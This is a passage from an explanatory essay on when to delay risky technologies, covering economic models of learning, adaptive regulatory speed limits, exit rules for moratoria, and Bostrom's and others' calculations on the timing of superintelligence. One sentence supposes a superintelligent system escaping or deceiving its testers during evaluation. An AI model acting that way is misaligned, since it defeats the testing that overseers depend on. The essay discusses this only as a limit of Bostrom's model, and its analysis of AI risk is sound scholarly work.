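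So the prospect of better science does not favour caution by itself. A government can use it as a reason to wait before allowing a new technology or before restricting an old one. It matters which choice is harder to reverse, and precautions can be hard to reverse too. Gollier and colleagues cite a model by the economist Charles Kolstad in which a society cannot recover money spent on pollution control, so the prospect of learning favours weaker controls at first. The condition on prudence matters less for a single irreversible launch, where the owners can compare the options directly, as in the example above.

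### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The chance of learning, *q*, depends on how people find out about the danger. Sometimes they learn from better theory or completed laboratory tests while the technology is unused, but sometimes they learn only by using it.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) studied a case in which the passage of time alone provides evidence about the danger. In their model, a new technology can spread through every sector and makes output grow faster, but it may lead to a disaster at an unknown date. If the disaster happens, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some of them cannot switch back. The longer they go without a disaster, the less likely it is that one will ever happen. The best policy in the model is to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add the others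 as confidence grows.

They illustrate this with a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. On these figures, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40. If output grows by 2% a year with the old technology and 2.6% with the new one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60.

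In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's power, and faster growth puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it. In the 2024 version, Acemoglu and Lensman limit the result to damages that are large and proportional to the technology's productivity. The second reason also depends on a household that lives forever, whereas a seventy-year-old would gain little from growth that arrives sixty years late.

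A more serious weakness is the assumption that news about whether the technology is dangerous arrives at the same rate however little people use it. Acemoglu and Lensman adopt it mostly for simplicity, though they add that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. That is plausible for software that some sectors already use, but not for the engineered soil bacterium, because ten years without an accident are no evidence of safety if the bacterium was kept in a freezer the whole time.

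Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. In his model, the chance of discovering a danger equals the share of potential users who have adopted the technology, so people learn nothing during a complete stop. Suppose that full use brings 1 unit of benefit in each of two periods, that a dangerous technology also does 5 units of damage in each, and that the chance of danger is 22%. Full use in the first period is worth 1 − 0.22 × 5 = −0.1 on average, so someone who could not learn about the danger would refuse the technology.

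If users can stop later, they should nevertheless adopt it fully at once. They lose 0.1 on average in the first period but find out whether the technology is dangerous. With probability 0.78 it is safe, and they gain 1 in the second period, so the whole plan is worth 0.68. If users can never stop, the best plan is to begin at about 44% of full use and expand only if no harm appears, which is worth only about 0.07. (These figures ignore discounting.)

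Gans compares what people should do in four situations with what they should do if they could learn nothing. Optimists here expect, on present evidence, that the technology will do more good than harm, and pessimists expect the reverse.

| How people discover the harm | If they can stop using the technology | If they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using it | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down; pessimists may start on a small scale |
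| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists should slow down; pessimists should still stay out |

Delay therefore makes most sense when people cannot undo the adoption of a technology but can learn about its dangers without adopting it. Gans thinks laboratory tests work best when their conditions match those outside, as they often do for drugs and buildings. They work less well when the harm comes from many people changing their behaviour at once. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change how a whole country behaves. He also warns that discovering a danger helps little if there is no good alternative by then, because a technology can advance so far along one path that switching becomes very hard. He therefore favours funding research into rival designs from the start.

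Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider a compromise in which a regulator first decides whether a new AI system is safe enough for immediate release. If not, the developer tests it on a limited number of users, and the regulator then approves or withdraws it. In the model, the chance of learning something rises quickly with the first few users and more slowly after that. For example, if a test on 10,000 people were certain to be informative, a test on 2,500 could have a 50% chance of being informative and a test on 100 a 10% chance. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real example of limited release, in which the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

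The value of a limited trial depends on how much it limits the possible damage. Suppose the owners of the hypothetical technology launch it at a tenth of full scale, and this is certain to reveal whether it is dangerous before they decide about the rest. If a tenth of the launch can do only a tenth of the damage, the plan is worth 67.8, far more than the 30 from launching everything now. But if even a small launch can set off the whole disaster, the plan is worth only 13.8, because the owners take the full risk and also postpone most of the benefit. Even a small release of the bacterium could set off the whole disaster, so a small field trial could be worse than either a sealed greenhouse trial or an immediate full release.

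Guerreiro and colleagues assume in their main model that a regulator can reverse the release. If nobody can reverse it, testing on users has no value in their model, and the regulator allows whatever is beneficial on present evidence and forbids the rest. This is too simple for many products, because even if a thousand people in a trial cannot undo its effects on themselves, what is learned from them can protect the millions who have not yet used the product.

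### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Most technologies allow some learning of both kinds. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine them in one model in *Technology Speed Limits*. A company decides how far to scale up a technology, and a regulator tries to influence that decision. The technology is either good, so that society gains more the larger it grows, or bad, so that society loses more. The company and the regulator start with the same estimate of the odds that it is good, but may learn more as the technology grows and as time passes. Some side effects appear only after long enough use at a large scale, so neither a long wait nor a rapid expansion alone would reveal them.

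Restraint is valuable because the company can raise the level of the technology or hold it steady, but can never lower it. If it stays at a low level this year and bad news arrives next year, it can stop there and limit the damage. It could not do this if it had already gone to a high level. But if the technology turns out to be good, society loses a year of larger benefits by waiting.

The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is, because it keeps a large share of the gains or escapes part of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator uses what it knows so far to work out the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and sets that level as the cap. The company may choose any level up to the cap and pays no tax. The regulator can raise the cap quickly if tests go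 well and freeze it if they go badly.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem proves that no policy has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit. They compare policies by their worst results, the maximin rule, because the regulator does not know how the company learns or exactly how much it likes risk. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then society cannot do better than if the regulator had controlled the technology directly. The speed limit guarantees society at least that outcome. If the company stays below the cap, it has usually learned something discouraging or wants to wait for more news. Since it likes risk more than society does, society would also want it to avoid any danger that makes it hold back.

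The regulator applies maximin only to what the company knows and wants, and still needs a probability that the technology is bad. The theorem therefore doesn't help in the case of the ecologist who refused to give any odds.

A regulator may announce a strict policy and later prefer another, and a company that expects this can take advantage of it. In their second theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator never has reason to replace partway through. This is important for a long delay because many successive governments would have to maintain it.

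Both theorems assume that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap, that there is only one company, with no rival abroad, and that the company is at least as willing to take risks as society is. These assumptions may fail in practice. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the cap should be and who should set it. The theorems don't always favour gradual growth over a complete stop, because the regulator's best cap might be zero for many years. A moratorium can serve as such a cap, as long as new evidence can raise it.

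Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a wait in which people make the technology safer as well as study it. In their model, a bad technology turns into a good one at some rate, which may be slower at large scales because the harms are harder to repair. The same kind of speed limit is still the best policy. This matters for step risks because learning that a step is dangerous only helps people avoid it, while making it safer lets them get its benefits too.

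### Choosing an exit rule

An exit rule states what will end a delay. A government can choose a date, a standard of evidence or a cap that it adjusts over time.

| Exit rule | What ends the delay | Who has to make the case | What happens if nobody learns anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The calendar | Anyone who wants to extend the delay | The technology goes ahead on the day |
| Stated level of evidence | Proof that meets the standard | Usually the developer | The delay continues indefinitely |
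| Adaptive cap | The regulator raises the cap in steps | The regulator, at every step | The cap stays where the original odds put it |

A fixed date for ending the wait is easy to understand and hard to dispute. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a version that bars the most dangerous sectors from using a technology until a set time. They show that a well-chosen ban can improve on no regulation when companies do not bear all the harm they cause. But a date chosen in advance may arrive before the crucial experiment finishes, or long after it has settled the question.

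A standard of evidence avoids that problem if somebody can meet it. The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which Gans discusses, combined the two approaches. It called for a pause of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and for safety protocols that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It did not say what should happen if nobody could meet that standard within six months.

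The right standard depends on what would be lost by gathering more evidence and how bad the disaster would be. Suppose each test of the invented technology uses up another fifth of the original benefit. Each test has an even chance of finding a real danger, never raises a false alarm, and misses dangers independently of the other tests. The owners give up if any test finds a danger and launch if none does.

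| Clean tests required | Remaining chance of disaster | Average value if the disaster costs 600 | Average value if it costs 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30 | −90 |
| 1 | 5.3% | 42 | −18 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 39 | 9 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 28.5 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 0.7% | 14.3 | 6.8 |

If the disaster causes a loss of 600, one test is best. A rule requiring the remaining risk to be below 1% would take four tests and leave people worse off than an immediate launch. If the loss is 1,800, three tests are best. This supports another line in the open letter, quoted by Koh and Sanguanmoo, that confidence should "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". If the loss is 60,000, no row in the table would justify a launch, and the owners should give up the technology unless somebody invents a better test. The loss from an existential catastrophe may be that large, especially on the impersonal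 view.

The burden of proof determines who wins when there is no evidence, and it also affects how quickly evidence appears. A developer who must show that a product is safe has a reason to pay for tests, and usually has the best access to the product. But developers also tend to be optimistic about their own products, as Guerreiro and colleagues assume, so a regulator should judge the test results itself instead of relying on the developer's confidence. Gollier and Treich warn that other groups may exploit a lack of scientific evidence for their own purposes, including protectionism. For example, a fertiliser company that would lose sales to the bacterium has a reason to say that the science is still unsettled. Under a fair rule, the developer would carry out specific tests, and anyone who wanted more would explain what a new test could reveal.

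The hardest case is a wait that ends with no new information, which is easy to confuse with a wait that ends with no bad news. If researchers ran a test that could have found the danger and it found nothing, the technology is probably safer than they thought. Without such a test, the odds of danger are the same as before. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator then use those original odds to decide, releasing the product if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and withdrawing it otherwise.

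There will often be pressure to wait again instead. In the first version of the example, launching after a fruitless wait is worth 12. Suppose a second wait would cost another 20 and again reveal the truth with probability *q*. If it also failed, launching would be worth −6, so the owners would give up. The second wait is therefore worth 54*q*, which beats launching if *q* is above about 0.22, whereas the first wait was worthwhile only if *q* was above 0.3. The owners now have less to lose by waiting, because the first wait has already used up much of the technology's value. Each extension can therefore look reasonable when proposed, even if the series amounts to a ban.

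However, a fruitless wait also suggests that *q* is lower than the owners had hoped. Before they extend the delay, they should be able to name an untried experiment and say why it might succeed. For the bacterium, that could be a greenhouse trial with a wider range of wild soils. If the ecologists can't suggest one, another ten years will probably leave the directors with the same odds, and the farmers will have gone without the bacterium without any benefit.

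## What does delay cost people alive now?

If a technology would save lives, people die while it is delayed. For the soil bacterium, most of them would be hungry children. For superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, they could include most people now alive, because such an AI might find cures for most diseases and for ageing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest account of this loss of life in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

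Bostrom compares developing AI to a dangerous operation for a heart patient, whereas some opponents compare it to Russian roulette, where anyone who declines to play is safe. Without the operation, the patient faces a state risk, a small daily chance of dying that adds up over the months. The operation is a step risk, taken once, that might kill the patient immediately or provide many healthy years. Waiting might allow a better surgeon to take over, but the patient could die first.

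About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, so about 620 million would die during a ten-year delay. The delay would be responsible for only some of those deaths, because even much better medicine would not prevent them all, including some deaths in accidents.

Bostrom counts only the length and quality of existing people's lives. He adopts this person-affecting view to see what follows from it, and leaves the value of later generations for another paper. He also treats superintelligence as launching on a single day, although in practice it would probably arrive gradually.

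### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person now alive can expect to live about 40 more years. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

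Suppose the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, and otherwise extends average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. The launch raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97%. If the technology extended average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is the risk at which launching and never launching give the same average lifespan. The calculation doesn't show that people should accept a risk just below that, and it leaves out the most important option here, which is launching later, when the danger may be smaller.

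### How long to wait

To find the best launch date, Bostrom uses five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *t* | Years from now until the launch | To be found |
| *m*₀ | Yearly death rate before the launch | 0.025, or 1 in 40 |
| *m*₁ | Yearly death rate after a successful launch | 1 in 1,400, or about 0.0007 |
| *p*₀ | Chance that a launch today would kill everyone | 20% or 50% |
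| *r* | Rate at which safety research reduces that chance | 0.05, or just under 5% a year |

After *t* years, the share of today's people still alive is exp(−*m*₀*t*), where exp is the exponential function, and the chance that a launch kills everyone has fallen to *p*₀exp(−*rt*). The average number of years that people now alive can expect is therefore

*E*(*t*) = [1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*)]/*m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × [1 − *p*₀exp(−*rt*)]/*m*₁.

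The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second part is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the average length of life afterwards, 1/*m*₁.

Waiting a little longer has two benefits: the launch becomes safer, and people live through the extra time whatever happens next. But some people die who would have survived the launch. Setting the derivative of *E*(*t*) to zero gives the point at which the benefits and the loss are equal. This happens when the chance of disaster has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), so the best wait is

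*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the result is zero or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

With the values in the table, people now alive gain on average from waiting only until the chance of disaster falls to about 32%. If it starts at 20%, they gain nothing by waiting, but if it starts at 50%, they should wait about 8.7 years.

| Launch date | Today's people still alive | Chance that the launch kills everyone | Chance of living through a successful launch | Average remaining life |
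|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 50% | 50% | 700 years |
| In 8.7 years | 80% | 32% | 54% | 770 years |
| In 20 years | 61% | 18% | 49% | 709 years |
| In 50 years | 29% | 4% | 27% | 413 years |
| Never | – | – | – | 40 years |

Delaying superintelligence by fifty years removes more than 90% of the danger, but 71% of the people now alive die before the delay ends. Even so, people alive now get ten times as many years on average as they would under a permanent ban. The argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a long delay. The "best" date still carries a 32% chance of killing everyone.

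The length of the wait depends on how quickly the technology becomes safer, but faster progress does not always mean a shorter wait.

| *r* | Chance of disaster at which to launch | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | None | None | 14.2 years |
| 0.05 | 32% | None | 8.7 years | 18.1 years |
| 0.1 | 19% | 0.3 years | 9.5 years | 14.2 years |
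| 0.2 | 11% | 3.1 years | 7.7 years | 10.0 years |
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.1 years | 3.0 years | 3.5 years |

The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate speed. If progress is very slow, a year of waiting reduces the danger too little to make up for the people who die in that year. If it is very fast, researchers soon remove most of the danger, and waiting longer brings little benefit. If a launch is almost certain to kill everyone and research cannot change that, the best choice is never to launch.

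### What makes the wait longer or shorter

The calculations so far have given a year of life in the distant future the same weight as one lived next year. But many people care less about benefits the later they come, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the present one, rather than 35 times as much, and the limit in the now-or-never calculation falls from 97% to 44%. The same discount rate raises the best wait in the main example from 8.7 years to 15.4.

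Discounting can also have the opposite effect if life after the launch is much better as well as longer, because impatient people then want the better life to start soon. Bostrom's formulas give these waits when the chance of disaster starts at 50% and *r* is 0.05:

| Life after a successful launch | No discounting | 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 8.7 years | 15.4 years |
| Twice as good | 8.4 years | 5.6 years |
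| Ten times as good | 8.2 years | 0.2 years |

Most people are also reluctant to gamble with their lives. Few would take a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, even with a small bonus. Bostrom allows for this by valuing each extra year of life somewhat less than the one before, at a rate from health economics studies. If life after the launch is twice as good and the discount rate is 3%, this adjustment raises the best wait from 5.6 years to about nine.

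Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Until somebody builds a superintelligent system, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which of their methods will still work. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress, several slower years and then a long period in which little improves. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before launching it.

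This plan depends on rates of progress that Bostrom chose for illustration. It also assumes that researchers can study the finished system without causing the disaster, because in his models the danger comes at launch. If the system could escape or deceive its testers, building it sooner would also bring the danger sooner.

Developers can use test results to decide when to launch a system, instead of setting a date in advance. In Bostrom's model of testing, the initial chance of disaster is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Researchers test the system each time they have reduced the danger by another fifth, and its chance of failing equals its current chance of causing disaster. By the first test, the average chance of disaster is 40%. A pass lowers it to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. The best policy in the model is to launch early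 after a series of passes and keep waiting after repeated failures. These crude tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% danger from a 20% one.

The harm from waiting also depends on what else kills people in the meantime. The best pause would be shorter if half-finished AI made wars or engineered diseases more likely, and longer if ordinary medicine slowed ageing. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting fifty years would then lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now. Anyone who wants a long delay therefore has a strong reason to support research on ageing. Bostrom considers such a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away, but he does not estimate its probability.

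### Who loses most by waiting

The best launch date for someone depends on how long they expect to live, which an average doesn't show. Suppose again that the chance of disaster starts at 50% and *r* is 0.05. If only lifespan matters, a launch today is best for someone who expects to live another ten years, while someone who expects another sixty should prefer to wait about 15. Waiting makes the launch safer, but the old and the sick are more likely to die before it happens.

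People whose lives are poor or miserable also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom points out that people in poor countries have, on average, fewer years left to wait than people in rich countries, because their shorter lifespans outweigh their younger age. If a government gives extra weight to helping the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, the best launch date is usually earlier.

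One view of fairness supports longer delays. On this view, it is bad to die before about seventy, but living far beyond that adds little. The old would then gain less from a launch, while the young could lose a normal lifespan. Bostrom replies that people tend to undervalue extra years in old age because they associate them with illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might cure. Even now, many old people want those years. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

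The argument about the poor is weaker than it looks because it assumes they would receive the new treatments. If only one person in ten received them, and the rest lived as long as they do now, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years instead of 1,400. The limit in the now-or-never calculation would fall to 77%, and it would be much lower for anyone who knew they were unlikely to receive the treatments.

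### Two assumptions about lifespan

The best launch date hardly depends on the exact figure of 1,400 years, provided that it is large, although this figure is the easiest to criticise because nobody has ever lived a tenth as long. In the main example, the wait would be 8.1 years even if a successful launch made people immortal. It would be about 13 years if people could expect another 200 years of life, 18 if they could expect 100, and 30 if they could expect 60. The date depends more on whether superintelligence would defeat ageing or only treat more diseases.

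Even on a person-affecting view, which counts only people now alive, the same formula can justify a very long delay when a technology offers less. Suppose the bacterium would save 200,000 lives a year, about one person in 40,000, but might kill everyone, and that researchers could reduce this danger by about 5% a year. The directors should then release it only once the chance of disaster is below about one in 3,000. They should release it now if the ecologist who said one in ten thousand is right, but wait 68 years if the one who said one in a hundred is right. So the short waits for superintelligence come mainly from the enormous benefit it might bring.

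A more serious weakness is the assumed death rate. At the real rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the world's people die each year, but in Bostrom's main example 2.5% do. He gets a realistic average of 40 more years of life by giving everyone the same yearly risk of death, whatever their age. Most people now alive are fairly young, and their risk will rise as they age, so fewer of them would die in the first years of a delay than he assumes.

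If the chance of disaster starts at 50%, using a death rate of 0.8% raises the best wait from 8.7 years to about 28. If it starts at 20%, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting about nine years. The true answers lie somewhere in between, because today's population would age during the wait and die at an increasing rate. A more realistic treatment of ageing would therefore support longer delays than the original figures do, even for people who accept the rest of the argument.

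### If the benefit is wealth

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much danger that wealth would justify. In his first model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Because the growth rate is ten times the yearly risk, continuing to use AI is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average consumption, which is below that threshold.

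That ratio rises as people get richer, because extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more. How quickly it rises depends on relative risk aversion, which Gollier and colleagues also used. If relative risk aversion is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start at either level of risk aversion.

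In a second model, Jones considers a danger that people face only once, when they first use the AI. He calculates the largest chance of extinction worth accepting, first if AI only speeds up growth and then if it also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Relative risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | The same growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
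| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When risk aversion is 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because consumption can improve a life only so much. Longer life has no such limit in the model, and it directly offsets the danger of death. This supports Bostrom's emphasis on medicine and makes the prospect of greater wealth a weak reason to hurry.

Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting for AI to become safer, although he says this may be the best course. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds a choice about pausing. After an error in the code was corrected in August 2025, some pauses turned out to be worthwhile in the model.

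Growiec and Prettner (2026, first released in 2025) reach a far more cautious result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. ("P(doom)" is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with growth of 30% after AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. With a discount rate of 3% and relative risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the takeover is worthwhile only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. That limit rises to about 45% if risk aversion is 1 and falls to about 0.001% if it is 2.

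Growiec and Prettner also ask how much people should pay to make AI safe if nobody can stop it. Even when risk aversion is only 1, it would be worth giving up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on safety research.

Their very low limits depend heavily on the high value they place on being alive. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death. In the 0.28% case, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with the six times that Jones estimates. With a ratio of six and their other assumptions unchanged, the limit rises from 0.28% to about 16%, which would still rule out many of the risks that AI experts mention.

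Another reason Growiec and Prettner differ from Bostrom is that they add up humanity's consumption over time, regardless of who is alive to enjoy it. If a grandmother dies and a baby takes her place, their total need not change. They accept that the case for taking the risk would be stronger if AI lowered mortality, but they answer that AI is far more likely to end humanity than the other threats it might remove, such as asteroids. This is a good reply to someone who wants superintelligence to protect the species. It doesn't answer the heart patient, because old age can kill everyone now alive without threatening humanity with extinction.

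### Consent and what people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation ignores what existing people want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life. Many people also care about what happens after they die. Häggström considers it unacceptable paternalism to risk these people's lives on the grounds that they are confused about their own interests.

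Bostrom discusses people's concern for others, but only for others who are now alive. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for her sake, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. That is plausible within families, but no opposite wish balances the wish that humanity should continue. A view that counts only existing people can still count this wish, since existing people have it.

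Häggström's second objection is that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, an omission he calls shockingly elitist. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

One reply is that dying people have not consented to a delay, just as the farmers had not consented to going without the bacterium. The dying have the most to lose by waiting, and the healthy would far outnumber them in a world vote. But both groups could take part in a vote, whereas a company that launches superintelligence on its own authority decides for everyone. A vote would also show whether people want the long lives that the calculation assumes they want. The lack of consent is therefore no reason to leave the decision to AI companies.

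Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the probability of disaster could also stand for the share of humanity that dies at the launch. The now-or-never calculation would then favour a launch certain to kill 97% of people, as long as the other 3% lived for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. Yet it seems less bad than a 97% chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. So anyone who rejects the certain deaths seems to have even more reason to reject the gamble.

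Part of the answer is that the 97% limit was never meant as a recommendation, and the later models add discounting, risk aversion and the option to wait. There may also be a moral difference between deliberately killing some people to benefit others and allowing a risky technology that might benefit everyone. Certain deaths for some would also make people's lives extremely unequal, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

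These replies explain why the certain deaths seem worse, but they don't make the gamble acceptable. In the later models, a 32% chance that everyone dies is still no worse than the certain death of 32% of people. Jones acknowledges that this is also true of his own model, and that people who see a difference between the two may want to accept less risk. Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary reason for the difference, since having children protects a population against individual deaths but not against extinction.

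Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the launch date and a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom argue for haste without defending it. That seems too harsh, since the restriction appears in the paper's subtitle and philosophers often work out what a single moral view implies. But readers may well remember the slogan about the harbour and forget the restriction, and the result changes a great deal without that restriction.

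In the main example with the original death rate, people now alive could delay the launch by nearly 22 years instead of 8.7 if they were willing to give up a tenth of their expected years to make the human future safer. The chance that the launch kills everyone would then fall from 32% to about 17%.

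## What does delay cost later generations?

Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves out people who do not yet exist. He had counted them in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) and concluded that a small gain in safety would justify a delay of millions of years.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

The 2003 paper begins by arguing that delay would cause an enormous loss. Bostrom supposes that an advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He estimates how many people could live there if star-powered computers ran human minds, and how many if all the settlers were biological.

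| | Minds run on computers | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars available | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People each star could support | 10²⁵ (10⁴² operations a second, at 10¹⁷ per mind) | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Hundred-year lives lost per year of delay | 10³⁶ | 10²¹ |

Even the lower figure comes to about 30 trillion lives for each second of delay, which Bostrom rounds up to a hundred trillion. Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible would seem to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

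But a delay loses only part of the settled future, while an existential catastrophe loses all of it. Suppose that *N* people could live at one time and that the stars would support them for *T* years. A delay of *D* years loses *N* × *D* years of life, and lowering the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point saves 0.01 × *N* × *T* years on average. The loss equals the gain when *D* is 0.01*T*. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of one billion is 10 million, so Bostrom concludes that lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

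*N* cancels out, so population size doesn't affect this comparison, but the length of the future does. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that a typical species lasts about a million years and that ours has already had about 300,000. If humanity gets the other 700,000, reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of 7,000 years. If civilisation has only another 10,000 years, the same reduction is worth a delay of a century, so a fifty-year wait would still be well worthwhile.

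The calculation also assumes that the future ends on a fixed date, for instance when the stars burn out. In that case, as Ord shows, delaying all progress by a year gives humanity an extra year at today's level of wellbeing and takes away one at the final level. The loss is the difference in wellbeing between those two years, however long the future is. But if humanity is going to destroy itself with some later invention, delaying all progress also postpones the end, so humanity gains a year at today's level and loses none. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), also by Ord, compares speeding up in such a world to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, because the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer. Ord doesn't claim to know which kind of ending humanity faces, and his argument is about moving all progress earlier or later,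 not about holding back one dangerous technology.

Bostrom's result changes on a person-affecting view. If nobody alive today could live long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. That would be a terrible disaster, but he puts it on roughly the same scale as world poverty and disease. If a cure for ageing let some people alive today live that long, they would have far more to gain, but only if the technology arrived before they died, so speed would matter as well as safety. At the current death rate of about 0.8% a year, 1% of people alive today would die during a 15-month delay and miss the benefit. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of about 15 months, rather than 10 million years. The life-expectancy models in Bostrom's later paper refine that figure without changing its scale.

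### Losing time and losing everything

On the impersonal view, delaying a technology by a century loses one ten-millionth of a billion-year future, but never developing it could lose nearly all of that future. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* contrasts two definitions of existential risk that treat this loss differently. Bostrom's covers any future in which humanity fails to reach technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. Permanently banning a technology needed to reach that point would therefore be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died. Ord's covers the destruction of humanity's potential. A civilisation that could build the technology but decides against it after careful thought keeps its potential, though it loses some if it can no longer reverse the decision.

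Few technologies matter that much. If the directors destroyed their soil bacterium and nobody ever made another, farmers would lose a good source of nitrogen and look for others. Superintelligence more plausibly does matter that much, because humanity might need it for much of what it could achieve.

For a technology of that kind, even a small chance that the delay never ends matters more than the delay's length. If a century-long moratorium had a one in ten million chance of becoming permanent, that chance would do as much harm as the century of waiting. A 1% chance of permanence would cancel the benefit of making the technology one percentage point safer. Anyone who defends a long delay for the sake of the far future should therefore care more about whether later generations will be free and able to end it than about how long it lasts.

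### The long reflection

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill think that humanity should at some point deliberately wait for a very long time. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord describes a three-phase strategy. Humanity first makes itself safe from existential catastrophe, which he compares to putting out the fires and installing alarms and sprinklers. It then spends as long as it needs working out what a good future would be, a period he and MacAskill call the long reflection. It starts creating that future only after the reflection is finished.

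*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's early statements of the case for waiting. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery, and MacAskill infers that we probably hold views that later generations will find just as appalling. If people settled the galaxy now, they might spread those errors irreversibly. He imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, and elsewhere suggests perhaps a million years. He compares 10,000 years in a future of billions of years to the few minutes a person might spend thinking before choosing a career.

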